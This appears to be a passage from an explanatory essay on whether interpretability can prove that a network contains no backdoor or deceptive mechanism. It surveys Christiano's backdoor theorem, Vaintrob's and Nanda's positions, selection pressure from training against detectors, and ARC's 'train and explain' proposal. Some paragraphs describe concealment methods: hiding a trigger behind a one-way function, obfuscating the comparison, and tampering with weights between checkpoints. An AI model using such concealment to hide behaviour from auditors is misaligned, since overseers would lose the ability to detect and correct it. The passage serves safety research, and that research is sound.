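An auditor might find the trigger by reading the weights, for instance if the network compares its input with a stored phrase. But a designer could store only a one-way function's output for that phrase. The network would apply the same function to each input and compare the output with the stored one. The auditor could see this comparison in the weights, but if the phrase is random and long enough, no efficient method would find an input that passes it.

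Obfuscation can hide the comparison too. Christiano and colleagues' theorem on backdoors implies that no efficient tool that has to work on every network can justify the claim that nothing harmful is hidden anywhere. The claim could still be justified for a narrower class, such as networks small enough for verification software. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces networks easy enough to check.

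### Does a guarantee have to cover the worst case?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that other methods are probably better for almost any purpose, especially countering deceptive alignment.

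In a reply to that critique, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the worst case is hopeless. He expects that the weights of any future network could hold deceptive behaviour that nobody can distinguish from harmless randomness. But he argues that learned systems are special, because training finds computations that are far from maximally cryptographic. He compares this with software. No method can verify every possible program, but engineers have formally verified many useful ones.

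Vaintrob also suggests that deception is a high-level behaviour. If only a few such behaviours are active at each word, checking all of them might take little compute. He calls these scenarios plausible but does not give any of them a probability above 50 percent.

Gradient descent can't recover a secret PRF from examples, which supports part of Vaintrob's argument. But this limit doesn't show that whatever gradient descent does learn is readable. Another researcher questioned his claim that existing tools robustly measure the complexity of learned algorithms, because the evidence he cited for large models came only from networks without nonlinear layers.

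Nanda questions the reliability of interpretability because networks represent more features than they have neurons, the best tools make errors, and it is hard to prove a negative. A researcher who finds no deceptive mechanism may have missed one, and Nanda asks whether understanding 90, 99 or even 99.99 percent of a model would be enough. These doubts do not depend on cryptography or on models deliberately hiding their thoughts.

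One commenter suggested that someone who understood 99.9 percent of a model could get around this problem by running only that part, which would leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another agreed in principle but said that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. A further objection was that the part someone claims to understand could still carry hidden information in the exact values of its activations.

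In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda described how his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer models and towards methods it can test on objective tasks with current models. The team has retreated from claims that something is absent from a model to claims it can check by experiment.

Others hold that a guarantee of absence has to cover the worst case, because someone may have selected the network to pass the test. Suppose one candidate network in a million is harmful and passes. A developer who trains a single network without regard to the test has a one in a million chance of getting such a network. Someone who searches ten million candidates can expect to find ten. Training a model against a detector can amount to such a search, even if nobody intends it.

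Vaintrob's argument is weaker here, because learned systems may stop being special once training rewards them for evading the tool. Winer wants estimates of catastrophic behaviour that stay accurate under this pressure. He believes this will require monitoring training as well as analysing the finished weights.

### What training data and checkpoints add

Obfuscating a program hides nothing from someone who watched it being done. A record of training could similarly help an auditor, and Vaintrob also thinks that access to the training process makes safety much easier to guarantee.

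An auditor with the training data can look for the examples that taught a behaviour, including worked steps that reveal a key. With checkpoints, the auditor can look for a mechanism before later training hides it, for example by teaching the model to omit its written steps. With the code and random seeds as well, the auditor could repeat part of the training run and check that it gives the same weights, provided the computation is reproducible. A mismatch could expose a component that the supplier wrote into the weights by hand.

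Spot checks would not be enough. If the supplier saved 500 checkpoints and tampered with the weights between only two of them, repeating ten randomly chosen segments would catch the tampering about 2 percent of the time. The auditor would have to repeat nearly the whole run or have a way to identify suspicious segments.

ARC proposes building an explanation of the network during training. In its "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, a second algorithm has the same random seeds as the training algorithm and updates the explanation as training updates the weights. Running both would take roughly twice as much compute as training alone.

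Such an explanation may be impossible to verify afterwards. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high. The second algorithm can record that the network was an unusual pick, but the weights may contain no short proof of this. An auditor who relies on the explanation therefore has to trust the training record, which a dishonest supplier could forge.

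ARC has not yet made the plan work for realistic networks. In 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial case of identifying structure and turning it into useful advice. He thinks good toy examples would be a major step forward, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".
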